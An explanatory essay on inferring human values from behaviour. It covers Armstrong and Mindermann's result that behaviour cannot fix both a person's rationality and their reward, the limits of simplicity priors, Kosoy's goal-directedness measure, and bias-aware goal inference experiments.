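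In Bayesian terms, what goes missing is the likelihood:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The likelihood is a sum over all planners, so it is undefined without P(p), a prior probability for each planner. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning avoids the theorem by assigning all the probability to one planner, which ambitious value learning can't do.

If a machine acts without knowing the reward function, then whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function will be at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from 2017 work by Everitt and colleagues on machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward.

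Let D be the largest possible regret, so that under some reward function R a good policy beats a bad one by D. Under −R, the bad policy beats the good one by D. For any policy the machine might follow, its shortfall from the good policy under R and its shortfall from the bad policy under −R add up to exactly D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

Suppose the machine in the café town knows only that the pit and each café are worth between −10 and 10, and that standing still is worth 0. Its largest possible regret is 20, which occurs if it walks to a place worth −10 when another is worth 10. If it stands still, its regret is at most 10, and no other policy has a lower maximum.

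The bound assumes that nothing has been ruled out, so every reward function and its negative both remain possible. It is also a worst-case bound, not an estimate of the likely result. A learner with some independent reason to think that people dislike falling into pits can expect to do a good deal better. Armstrong and Mindermann call attempts to optimise the person's reward function "essentially futile" without assumptions about the person's rationality. That is a fair description of what can be guaranteed, but too strong as a prediction of how well such attempts will do.

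### Five explanations of the same walk

Theorem 1 matters more because the unwanted pairs are easy to construct. Armstrong and Mindermann build several from the policy alone. These *degenerate* pairs fit the behaviour, but an observer can learn nothing sensible about the person from them.

One pair combines a planner that ignores its reward function and always returns π with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function R_π that gives 1 for doing what the person does in each state and 0 for doing anything else. The person's action then always has the highest immediate reward, so the greedy planner takes it.

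More pairs come from turning things upside down. For any planner p, define the negated planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so that it treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. Negating the reward function as well cancels this out:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

Double negation turns the greedy pair into a person who hates what they do and always picks the option they hate most. It turns the true pair into a person whose values are exactly the opposite of the real person's, and who is exactly as bad at pursuing those values as the real person is good at pursuing their own.

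The walker in the café town sees only two steps ahead, goes to café A from junction 1 and to café B from junction 2. All five pairs below predict the same behaviour there and everywhere else. (The greedy reward function here gives 0 for the person's own move and −1 for any other. With 1 and 0, a walk that ends on arrival would again reward detours. The greedy planner behaves the same either way.)

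| Planner | Reward function | What a perfect planner with this reward function does from junction 1 | Result by the true values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sees two steps ahead (the truth) | A 4, B 10, pit −10 | Walks to B | 10 |
| Greedy | −1 for any move the person wouldn't make | Walks to A, as the person does | 4 |
| Greedy, negated | +1 for any move the person wouldn't make | Stands at the junction, collecting points | 0 |
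| Ignores its reward function | Zero everywhere | Anything | −10 to 10 |
| Sees two steps ahead, negated | A −4, B −10, pit 10 | Walks into the pit | −10 |

According to the last pair, the person at junction 2 can see all three places, longs for the pit, and walks to café B because it is the one they want least. This explanation is absurd as psychology, but it never makes a false prediction. A machine that accepted it and tried to help by correcting the person's supposed mistakes would lead them into the pit.

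Behaviour doesn't settle how irrational the person is, either. The walker's regrets at the two junctions are 14 and 20 under the negated true pair, rather than 6 and 0. The person has never made a mistake under either the greedy pair or the pair with zero reward.

The same ambiguity can make it unclear whether a machine has helped someone or overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a machine that can change what a person does, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery, until the person perfectly pursues some new goal. One pair compatible with the person's behaviour describes a rational person who values the new goal whenever they are in the altered condition, which makes the interference look harmless. Another describes a person whose values never changed and whose behaviour no longer serves them, so the interference counts as a loss.

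### Ruling out the strange planners

It seems fair to count something as a planner only if it responds to its reward function, because someone who would walk to café A whether they loved or hated it isn't pursuing anything.

Responsiveness is a sensible requirement, but an observer can't learn from behaviour whether a person meets it. It concerns what the person would do if they had different values, and the observer sees only the policy that goes with the values they actually have. Theorem 1 already assumes that the observer knows all of that policy. Requiring responsiveness therefore means assuming something about people in advance.

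Requiring a planner to respond to rewards also excludes too little. The negated planner is fully responsive, since swapping the values of the two cafés changes its policy whenever the same swap would change the original planner's policy under the opposite rewards. The greedy planner responds to rewards too. The observer could also assume that people tend to get more of what they want. Few people would object to that, and it excludes both negated planners, but the greedy planner easily satisfies it. Excluding the greedy planner takes another assumption, perhaps that people care about where they are going as well as about each step they take.

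Some rival explanations would pass all of these tests. For example, a walker might plan perfectly but find each step tiring enough to subtract 3.5 from the value of the trip. Café A is then the right choice from junction 1. From junction 2, B is worth 6.5 after subtracting the tiredness and A is worth −3, so the walker goes to B. This is a plausible person, and they make the same choices at both junctions as the short-sighted walker. A machine that settled on this explanation would stop at café A, and if the steps weren't really tiring, it would give up 6 for no reason. The learner's designer has to use something other than these choices to decide between tiredness and short-sightedness, or at least to say how likely each is.

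Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what counts as a value or an error that can't be derived from observed behaviour alone. Whether a general preference for simpler explanations could replace them is a separate question.

### What the person believes

So far the observer has known what each action leads to and assumed that the person knows too. But a walker might pass up café B because they wrongly think it's closed. False beliefs are part of the planner, and they can reverse the values the observer infers.

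Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house of kings and tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that four tens are unlikely. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a big pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but her call is rational under either.

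An observer could try to settle the question by watching a hand in which Alice knew Bob's cards. This would probably work for a human observer. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who interpret one another this way are already making a huge number of normative assumptions.

Knowing an AI system's goal isn't enough to determine its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a case that favours the observer, who can see the circumstances of each decision, the decision itself and how well things turned out by the system's own measure. The system chooses optimally given its beliefs and is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

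In their example, the system chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects how well a patient does. Treatment A works for 60% of ordinary patients and treatment B for 40%. The patients then also start taking a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that both match all the existing data. Under the first, A now works for 80% of patients and B for 20%. Under the second, A works for 40% and B for 80%, so the system should switch to B. The two sets agree about patients whose blood pressure was already at the fixed level but disagree about the other three-fifths, and there are no records of how those patients would respond.

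An observer can't tell from the system's behaviour which set it holds, so can't predict which treatment it will choose. An observer can sometimes use behaviour to rule out at least one decision in the new environment, and Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when this is possible. Loosely, it is easier when the new conditions were already common in the old environment. But their observer knows the goal and that the system chooses optimally. An observer of people usually knows neither, and has to work out goals, beliefs and errors from the same record of behaviour.

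### From is to ought

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of a gap that the philosopher David Hume identified in his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argued that statements about what is true never imply a conclusion about what ought to be without a further premise. In the comparison, the person's behaviour is what is, and their reward function is what ought to be, since it sets the machine's goal. The missing premise is an assumption about the planner.

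The comparison is only partly convincing, because what someone wants seems to be a fact about them, more like what they remember than what they are obliged to do. If so, Theorem 1 describes a familiar problem, where the available evidence doesn't settle which theory is right, and another kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the brain, might settle the question.

Hume's point has more force when we call something a mistake. Suppose neuroscientists found the exact mechanism that keeps the walker from considering anything more than two steps away. They would still have to decide whether it stops the walker from getting to the café they want, or whether not fussing over distant cafés is part of how the walker wants to live. A more detailed description of the mechanism wouldn't obviously settle that.

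People make such judgements about each other all the time and often agree, even though Theorem 1 applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn by observation, and hope that a small set of these would be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

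## Whether simplicity can pick out the true values

In a note introducing Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Shah asks whether machine learning could work out a person's biases and rewards together, and answers, "Not without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann prove part of the case that Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, can't replace those assumptions, and they argue for the rest. The hope was that a learner that favoured simple explanations might pass over the strange ones without knowing anything about human psychology. For example, it seems simpler to suppose that the walker likes café B than that they long for the pit and go to café B because they want it least.

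### Simplicity as a probability

The usual measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object:

K(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x

A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis h for every extra bit:

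P(h) ∝ 2^(−K(h))

No program can compute K for every string. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) gives the classic proof. A program that could compute K could also search for the first string with complexity above a billion bits and print it. But that program would be far shorter than a billion bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. A real learner can therefore only approximate the prior, while Armstrong and Mindermann's results concern the ideal version.

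Such a prior usually rescues learning from *no-free-lunch theorems*, which show that no learner beats any other when we average over every possible world. After seeing 010101, a learner that considers all continuations equally likely has no reason to expect a 0 next. The simplicity prior supplies one, since the program that keeps alternating is shorter than nearly all the programs that change course. (Philosophers still argue about how much this justifies. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, defend simplicity-seeking algorithms as a pragmatic basis for practical methods, and not as a proof that the razor is right.)

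The prior doesn't have to be very good, because evidence can correct it. Suppose the true theory takes 20 more bits to describe than a rival. The prior then favors the rival by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. If the true theory correctly predicts 20 events with certainty, and the rival gave each of them a 50% chance, the two theories become equally likely.

Observing more behaviour cannot correct the prior over compatible planner-reward pairs. They all predict exactly the same behaviour, so the odds between any two of them stay where the prior set them. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No observation could distinguish these theories, but a physicist doesn't need to, because both give the same predictions. Compatible planner-reward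 pairs also give the same predictions, but a machine that maximised the reward function from one pair could act very differently from a machine that maximised the reward function from another.

### Short routes to strange explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a whole pair, meaning the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Take the shortest pair compatible with someone's behaviour, whatever it may be. Applying its planner to its reward function produces the policy π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs:

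- For the indifferent planner, write "return π whatever the reward function" and attach a reward of zero.
- For the greedy planner, write a reward function that gives 1 if an action is the one π prescribes and 0 otherwise, and attach a planner that looks through the actions for the highest immediate reward.
- For its negation, do the same and then reverse the sign of both parts.

If these instructions never take more than c bits, then

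K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

This is Proposition 7. The constant c depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if its c is small enough. They argue that ordinary languages should qualify. For instance, finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop, a comparison and a variable to store the best action so far.

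### What a few bits are worth

A small difference in length can make a huge difference in probability. Suppose c is 20 and the true pair is the shortest. A degenerate pair could then be 20 bits longer, which would make it about a million times less probable under the prior. In most programming languages 20 bits is less than three characters of text, so a realistic c could easily be hundreds of bits, and the odds in favour of the true pair could be far higher. Proposition 7 is therefore compatible with Occam's razor favouring the true pair.

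The argument also depends on d, the number of bits by which the true pair is longer than the shortest compatible one. The prior odds in favour of the true pair over any of the degenerate pairs are at most 2^(c − d) to 1. Here are those odds for c = 20.

| Extra length of the true pair (d) | Best possible odds for the truth against a degenerate pair |
| --- | --- |
| 0 bits | About a million to 1 in favour |
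| 20 bits | Even |
| 120 bits | About 10^30 to 1 against |

So the case against the razor needs d to be larger than c, and Proposition 7 gives no information about d.

A NeurIPS reviewer noticed the weakness in the draft that Armstrong and Mindermann submitted in 2018. The draft placed the degenerate pairs among the simplest N pairs, but N grew exponentially with a constant that the draft did not limit. The reviewer also thought the draft did not sufficiently justify its assumption that the facts about a person's biases remain complex even for someone who knows the whole policy. The reviewer thought the central claim probably held anyway, but asked for more rigorous support. Armstrong and Mindermann explained the assumption in their reply, and the reviewer was convinced and raised the score. In the published paper, the claim that sensible pairs are longer is a conjecture.

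### Whether a sensible explanation costs more

Conjecture 9 is that the complexity of a *reasonable* pair, one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is not close to the minimum, which means d is large.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a standard rule about complexity, the chain rule:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x), apart from a small logarithmic term

Here K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x. Let x be the person's policy and y a map of their errors, giving the regret in every state. A reasonable pair determines both, so, roughly,

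K(reasonable pair) ≥ K(policy) + K(errors | policy)

The degenerate pairs need little extra information to identify a person's mistakes. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake, and under the negated greedy pair, every step is a mistake of the same size. Conjecture 9 therefore depends on how much extra information it takes to get from everything a person does to an account of which actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

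Armstrong and Mindermann point to how detailed human bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to get such effects right for each person. But this isn't strong evidence for the conjecture, because the policy already includes what a person would pay for each good with any digits in mind. It leaves out the judgment that the taste of the chocolate should matter to the price and the digits shouldn't, and that judgment might be quite short.

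The evidence that the verdicts vary is stronger. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a set of choices between gambles in which many people break the standard rules of rational choice. In a study of it, people disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect what people report about their own values. Someone who knows only the policy would therefore need extra information to pick one set of verdicts. However, the learner may not need to pick a particular set. If a thousand different sets would all lead to a machine that people were happy with, accepting any of them reduces the extra information needed by about ten bits.

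Short rules for finding people's errors also tend to give wrong answers in some cases. A reader of Armstrong's essay described a machine that sees someone drink coffee every day and concludes that they don't want it and just can't wake up without it. The same machine might conclude that people do want heroin, since anyone who tried it would then act as if they wanted it, and that not taking it is a mistake. Most people would accept the first conclusion at least some of the time but never the second. A rule that distinguishes the two cases has to be longer than "trust what they would do after trying it", though nobody knows how much longer.

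The last argument for the conjecture is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as an indication, not a proof. It is fairly weak evidence, because nobody has ever had a complete human policy to work from or a way to compute the shortest program for one.

A more direct reason Conjecture 9 could be false is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may already contain their goals. Suppose the walker visits a thousand towns with the same kinds of places in them. The shortest program for all those walks probably stores what each kind of place is worth and a rule for looking two steps ahead. Every degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so its shortest version would contain those same values and that rule, plus some extra code. The true pair would then be the simplest,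 so d would be zero and the razor would select it.

Physicists rely on something similar. They could replace the laws of nature with a "law" that ignores the initial conditions of the universe and lists everything that happens. By the reasoning behind Proposition 7, this "law" would be at most slightly longer than the shortest account. Hardly anyone rejects Occam's razor in physics for this reason, because the shortest way to produce the list is presumably to start from the real laws.

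The objection is clearly right for the made-up walker, but for real people it depends on a guess about how brains work. The shortest program for a human being might have many interacting parts, none of which is obviously the goal. Someone would then have to decide which parts a machine should serve and which it should improve on, and that decision is the extra information that Conjecture 9 is about. Given Christiano's account of the messy processes behind human decisions, the conjecture is more likely true than not, but it is still unproven, and the case against the degenerate pairs depends on it.

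### A superintendent who loves repair bills

The problem of negation doesn't depend on Conjecture 9. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function adds at most c bits to the pair's length, and reversing them again restores the original. So the original and reversed pairs differ in length by at most c bits, however complex they are (Proposition 8).

There is no reason why the true pair of reward function and planner should always be the one without the extra minus signs. If it were, a twenty-bit difference in length could again favour it by a million to one. In the bus garage, the superintendent who cares only about cost has a reward function equal to minus the bill, and he picks the plan with the highest total reward. In the negated description, his reward function is the bill itself, and he picks the plan with the lowest total reward. "Lowest" is no longer than "highest",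 and the second reward function has one fewer minus sign. If anything, a simplicity prior would favour the negated description, in which he wants to spend as much as possible on buses but plans so badly that he spends as little as possible. A machine that tried to help him on that basis would increase the bill, for example by fitting every bus with a new engine every month.

If we assume that people tend to get more of what they want, we can still rule out the negated pair, but that assumption cannot come from comparing program lengths.

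### Other ways of measuring simplicity

Complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes complexities by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claims to reasonable languages. This restriction deals with deliberate rigging, since a designer who made the true pair short on purpose would have to know it already. But it doesn't settle which ordinary language to use, and that choice might affect whether d is larger than c, because a translator can easily take thousands of bits.

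A learner could also count how long a program takes to run, which makes some sense for a brain that has to act in time. The greedy pair looks slow, because its planner has to work out what the person would do each time it checks an action, and it checks every action. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. With a thousand possible actions, the greedy pair takes about a thousand times as long to run as the policy, but that adds only 10 bits. Adding the running time itself would be a much heavier penalty, but a planner that could read the source code of its reward function could detect that it contains the policy and run the policy just once. The indifferent planner doesn't use its reward function, so it is about as fast as the policy. The true pair might still be both shorter and faster, which is the same open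 question as before.

Limiting the complexity of only one component doesn't help, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three standard degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that a planner could ignore the reward function in some situations and follow it greedily in the others, which allows the complexity to be divided between the two components in any proportion. They add that most such suggestions they have heard come from a wish to avoid the result, not from a principled view of what planners and rewards are. Requiring balance wouldn't exclude the negated true pair either, because negation barely changes the length of either component.

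### Crediting a goal when behaviour serves it well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents for AI alignment, weighs the simplicity of a goal against how unusually well the person's behaviour achieves it. The second part comes from a measure of intelligence in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Written for a utility function U and a policy π, it is

g = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]

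Here U(π) is the utility that the policy can expect, and π′ is a policy drawn at random from some baseline. If one random policy in a million does at least as well as the person, g is about 20 bits. Kosoy's rule then gives each candidate goal the probability

P(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)] = 2^(g − K(U))

A goal's score rises by one bit each time the share of policies that serve it equally well halves, and falls by one bit for each bit needed to describe the goal.

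The town with two cafés is small enough to test this by hand. From each of the two junctions, someone can stand still or end up at café A, café B or the pit, so there are 16 policies if we count only destinations. We treat these as equally likely and add up the results from both junctions. The person goes to A from junction 1 and to B from junction 2.

| Supposed goal | Policies that do at least as well as the person | g in bits |
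| --- | --- | --- |
| A 4, B 10, pit −10 (the truth) | 3 of 16 | 2.4 |
| A −4, B −10, pit 10 | 15 of 16 | 0.1 |
| Zero everywhere | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| −1 for any move the person wouldn't make | 1 of 16 | 4 |
| The true values, minus 3.5 for every step | 1 of 16 | 4 |

The rule handles negation well. The true goal and its negative take almost the same number of bits to describe, so the comparison depends on g, and the true goal comes out ahead by 5 to 1 even in this tiny town. The lead grows as the person makes more decisions that serve their values better than chance. In effect, the rule contains the assumption that people tend to get what they want.

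It doesn't exclude indifference outright. A goal of zero everywhere gains no bits and takes almost none to describe, so its total is about zero, and the true goal has a higher total only if g is larger than K(U). With two junctions, g is 2.4 bits, which is less than it takes to describe what three places are worth. Over a lifetime of decisions, g might exceed the length of a description of someone's values, provided the values are a good deal simpler than the behaviour.

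The contrived goal of doing exactly what the person does has the highest possible g, but describing it means describing the policy. Picking one of 16 equally likely policies takes 4 bits, which cancels the goal's g of 4 bits, so this goal also scores zero. This result depends on the baseline. Suppose someone makes a million yes-or-no decisions, and a 100,000-bit program can reproduce them all. If the baseline policies flip a coin for each decision, the contrived goal has a g of a million bits and a description of only 100,000 bits, so it wins easily. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior for the baseline. The person's exact policy then has a probability of about 2^(−100,000), so g is only about 100,000 bits and the length of the description cancels it. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, likewise expects contrived goals to fail a later version of the test.

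Systematic errors are harder to handle. The last goal in the table, that of a walker who finds every step tiring, fits the behaviour 1.6 bits better than the true goal. That isn't enough to make up for the extra number in its description. But a goal that counts a café only if it's within two steps matches a short-sighted walker's behaviour at every junction in every town. Its advantage grows with each mistake the walker makes, while the words "within two steps" add to its description only once. Given enough data, the rule will select this goal, in which distant cafés don't matter. The walker's consistent error becomes part of the goal because the formula has no planner that could account for it.

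*Goal-directedness*, an essay on scoring goals by accuracy and simplicity, gives the example of a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. The goal of collecting sugar explains the wasp's behaviour reasonably well, but the goal of ending up in the trap scores higher. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds a related measure from maximum causal entropy, based on how well the hypothesis that a system is optimising some utility function predicts what it does. Better prediction alone wouldn't rule out the wrong goal for the wasp, since wanting to be trapped predicts its behaviour very well.

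Kosoy doubts that irrationality is a basic fact about human preferences. People who learn that they are behaving irrationally often change what they do, which suggests to Kosoy that the causes are limited computation or information, random noise, and errors that disappear as an agent improves. But even a perfect agent's behaviour may not determine its goal. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions with the same ideal policy must be nearly equivalent in a technical sense, but readers of Kosoy's agenda found counterexamples. One changes the utility function only after an action the agent never takes. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and proposed to repair it. Another reader pointed out that a short program optimising by brute force could score low on the measure, because a simplicity baseline already gives short programs a high probability. Kosoy replied that the version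 without limits on computation is only a toy model.

Kosoy also acknowledges a problem for any machine meant to do better than the person it learns from. The goal can presumably be inferred exactly only as g goes to infinity, when the person is already acting optimally and has nothing to gain from help. At any finite g, mistakes in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of better planning. Kosoy suggests giving the machine an advantage the person lacks, such as faster hardware. This would increase the machine's potential gain from planning, but it wouldn't make the inferred goal more accurate.

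## Assuming a known pattern of human error

One way around Theorem 1 is to assume that people make particular kinds of errors. The learner then considers only one planner, or a small family of planners that differ in a few numbers, such as how steeply someone discounts the future. This lets ordinary Bayesian inference work again. Shah points out in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that the assumed errors may be wrong, though the result might still be good if they are close to the real ones.

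### Choices that reverse as the time approaches

Psychologists often describe impatience as *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and a larger k means steeper discounting. If k = 1, someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55, and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, the same person compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44, and prefers to wait for the $110. But when day 30 comes, the comparison is again between 100 and 55, and they take the $100.

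This reversal happens for any k above 0.1. A constant discount factor γ can't produce it, because each extra day of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, whether that day is tomorrow or a month away.

How someone plans also depends on whether they see the reversal coming. A *naive* planner expects to weigh things later as they do now, while a *sophisticated* planner predicts the change and plans around it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write both as

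EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

Here U(s, a) is the undiscounted reward, and the average is over the next states s′ and the actions a′ that the person expects to take there. The naive planner predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, while the sophisticated planner uses 0, the delay that will apply when the person chooses a′. Both choose actions with some random noise, as in noisy rationality.

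In a made-up example, the direct route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. A doughnut gives 12 on arrival and −10 one step later, while lunch at the café gives nothing on arrival and 10 one step later. The doughnut shop is three steps from the start. The café is four steps from the start, or seven by a back street that avoids the shop. With k = 1 per step, the values are as follows.

| Where the person is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
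| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start, taking the direct way | 12/4 − 10/5 = 1 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| At the start, taking the back street | not on the route | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 12 − 10/2 = 7 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

The naive planner sets off directly for the café and stops for a doughnut. The sophisticated planner realises that it would stop for a doughnut on the direct route, and takes the back street because the doughnut is worth only 1 when judged from the start.

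Without discounting, the doughnut is worth 2 and the café 10, so the naive planner has a regret of 8. That figure depends on treating the undiscounted rewards as the person's values and the discounting as an error. This is a normative assumption in the error model, and someone who cares more about the present might reply that they lost nothing.

### False beliefs, short horizons and distorted odds

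Evans and colleagues model false beliefs by giving the planner a probability for each state the world might be in. The planner chooses whatever looks best on average under those probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as it sees more. The observer infers these beliefs along with the rewards.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models other biases by changing one part of the equation for optimal planning at a time. For a short horizon, it applies the equation only h times, so rewards more than h steps away don't affect the plan. Lowering the discount factor can also make someone short-sighted.

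Two of the modelled biases distort probabilities. For the illusion of control, the model raises each transition probability to a power n and rescales the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, an action that works 80% of the time seems to work 94% of the time. For optimism, the model multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales again. When ω is positive, good outcomes seem likelier than they are. Another modelled bias leaves the probabilities unchanged but shrinks large gains and losses and weights losses differently from gains.

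### Inferring the preference and the bias together

Evans and colleagues tested joint inference on simulated walks around a small map with a noodle shop, a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. One walker, Alice, takes the shortest path towards the café, then turns into the second doughnut branch on the way. She would have gone to the first branch, which was closer, if she had wanted a doughnut all along, and would have kept walking if she had preferred the café. Another walker, Beth, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

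Their program tries many combinations of rewards, beliefs, noise and steepness of discounting, and three types of person: naive, sophisticated, or without discounting. It gives all values within set limits the same prior probability, then computes how well each combination explains the walk. It infers that Alice is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist them. In the made-up walk above, the same reasoning would put the café's value between 6 and 21.

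The program can also account for mistaken beliefs. If the noodle shop is closed but Beth might not know that, she may have taken the long way round because she wanted noodles.

In one case, the person takes three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. A model that leaves out time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because the person took a detour on the café walk to avoid the doughnuts.

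They then compared the program with human judges:

- 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk after seeing two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.
- Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. For each walk, the program and the judges had the same three explanations at the top. Both found false beliefs and ordinary preferences more plausible than time inconsistency, which fits only if the rewards fall in a narrow range.
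- When 50 people judged the three walks together, 54% thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

The last result is close to the program's 59%, but it is also compatible with an even split. Agreement with human judges only suggests that the program interprets people as other people do. Alice has no real preferences to check the answer against, and the judges could share a mistake. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

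### People who stop planning early

In the model of Evans and colleagues, hyperbolic discounters may weigh the future badly, but they still work out where every path leads. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. Its simulated person searches for a route to a goal by exploring possible future states, and stops after a random number of them, about 38 on average with the paper's settings. The person tends to continue the search from the state with the lowest estimated total cost, but sometimes picks a worse one. The estimate adds the cost so far to a rough guess at what remains. The person then follows the resulting partial plan, and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

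A person like this can make mistakes they can't undo. In one puzzle, the goal is to reach one of three gems in a maze of locked doors, and each key works only once. The person uses a key on a door that leads towards the blue gem without realising that they needed to fetch two other keys first, and never gets there. The learner still infers that they wanted the blue gem. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the person acts, it extends the plans and discards the hypotheses that no longer fit.

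Eight people watched ten recordings from this maze, six of which included detours or failures, and guessed the goal every six steps. Their average guesses correlated at 0.89 with the replanning learner's and at 0.51 with those of a learner that assumed noisy rationality. In one recording, the person turned back for a key they had passed. The viewers switched their guess to the gem that needed that key, but the noisy-rationality learner kept guessing another gem, because random noise makes it fairly likely that someone will undo a step for no reason.

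Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured accuracy in four settings: driving a taxi passenger to a destination, the maze, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. The table shows the share of recordings in which each learner ranked the true goal first after seeing three-quarters of the actions. The learner in the last column received the recordings in advance, so it could focus its calculations on the states that mattered.

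| Setting | Possible goals | Replanning | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality, recordings in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Maze | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the maze and the server attacks, ordinary noisy rationality did no better than guessing, largely because of the computation it required. The servers can be in about 10^30 different states, and the learner couldn't finish planning for them. When it had the recordings in advance, noisy rationality overtook the replanning model in all four settings. But replanning, the better error model, was more useful early on. After a quarter of the actions in the maze, the replanning learner ranked the right goal first 74% of the time, against 44% for noisy rationality with advance access. The replanning learner was also more confident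 in the true goal after three-quarters of the actions in every setting except the taxi.

The simulated people who made detours and mistakes were generated with the same replanning model that the learner assumed, which gave that learner an advantage. But it also identified the correct goal in 79% of the maze recordings and 73% of the block recordings from five real people. In every case the learner chose from a short list of goals, which is much easier than finding out how someone weighs everything they care about.

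### Wider goals and limited attention

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) relaxes this restriction. Its algorithm builds on Zhi-Xuan's and can infer goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) replaces the list of goals with short computer programs. A robot sees one to three demonstrations of a task, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size. A model trained on images and text proposes programs that might describe the intention, and a planner scores each program by how rational the demonstrations would be if that program were correct. The scores guide the next round of proposals. The robot then applies the best program in a new scene. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of robots without this scoring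 after one demonstration, and 28 points higher after three.

This system still treats people's errors as random, both in choosing a plan and in carrying it out. Its knowledge of what people plausibly want comes from the image-and-text model, so the demonstrations don't have to supply it. For household tasks, that knowledge may well be a good substitute for a list of normative assumptions, although nobody has written the assumptions down.

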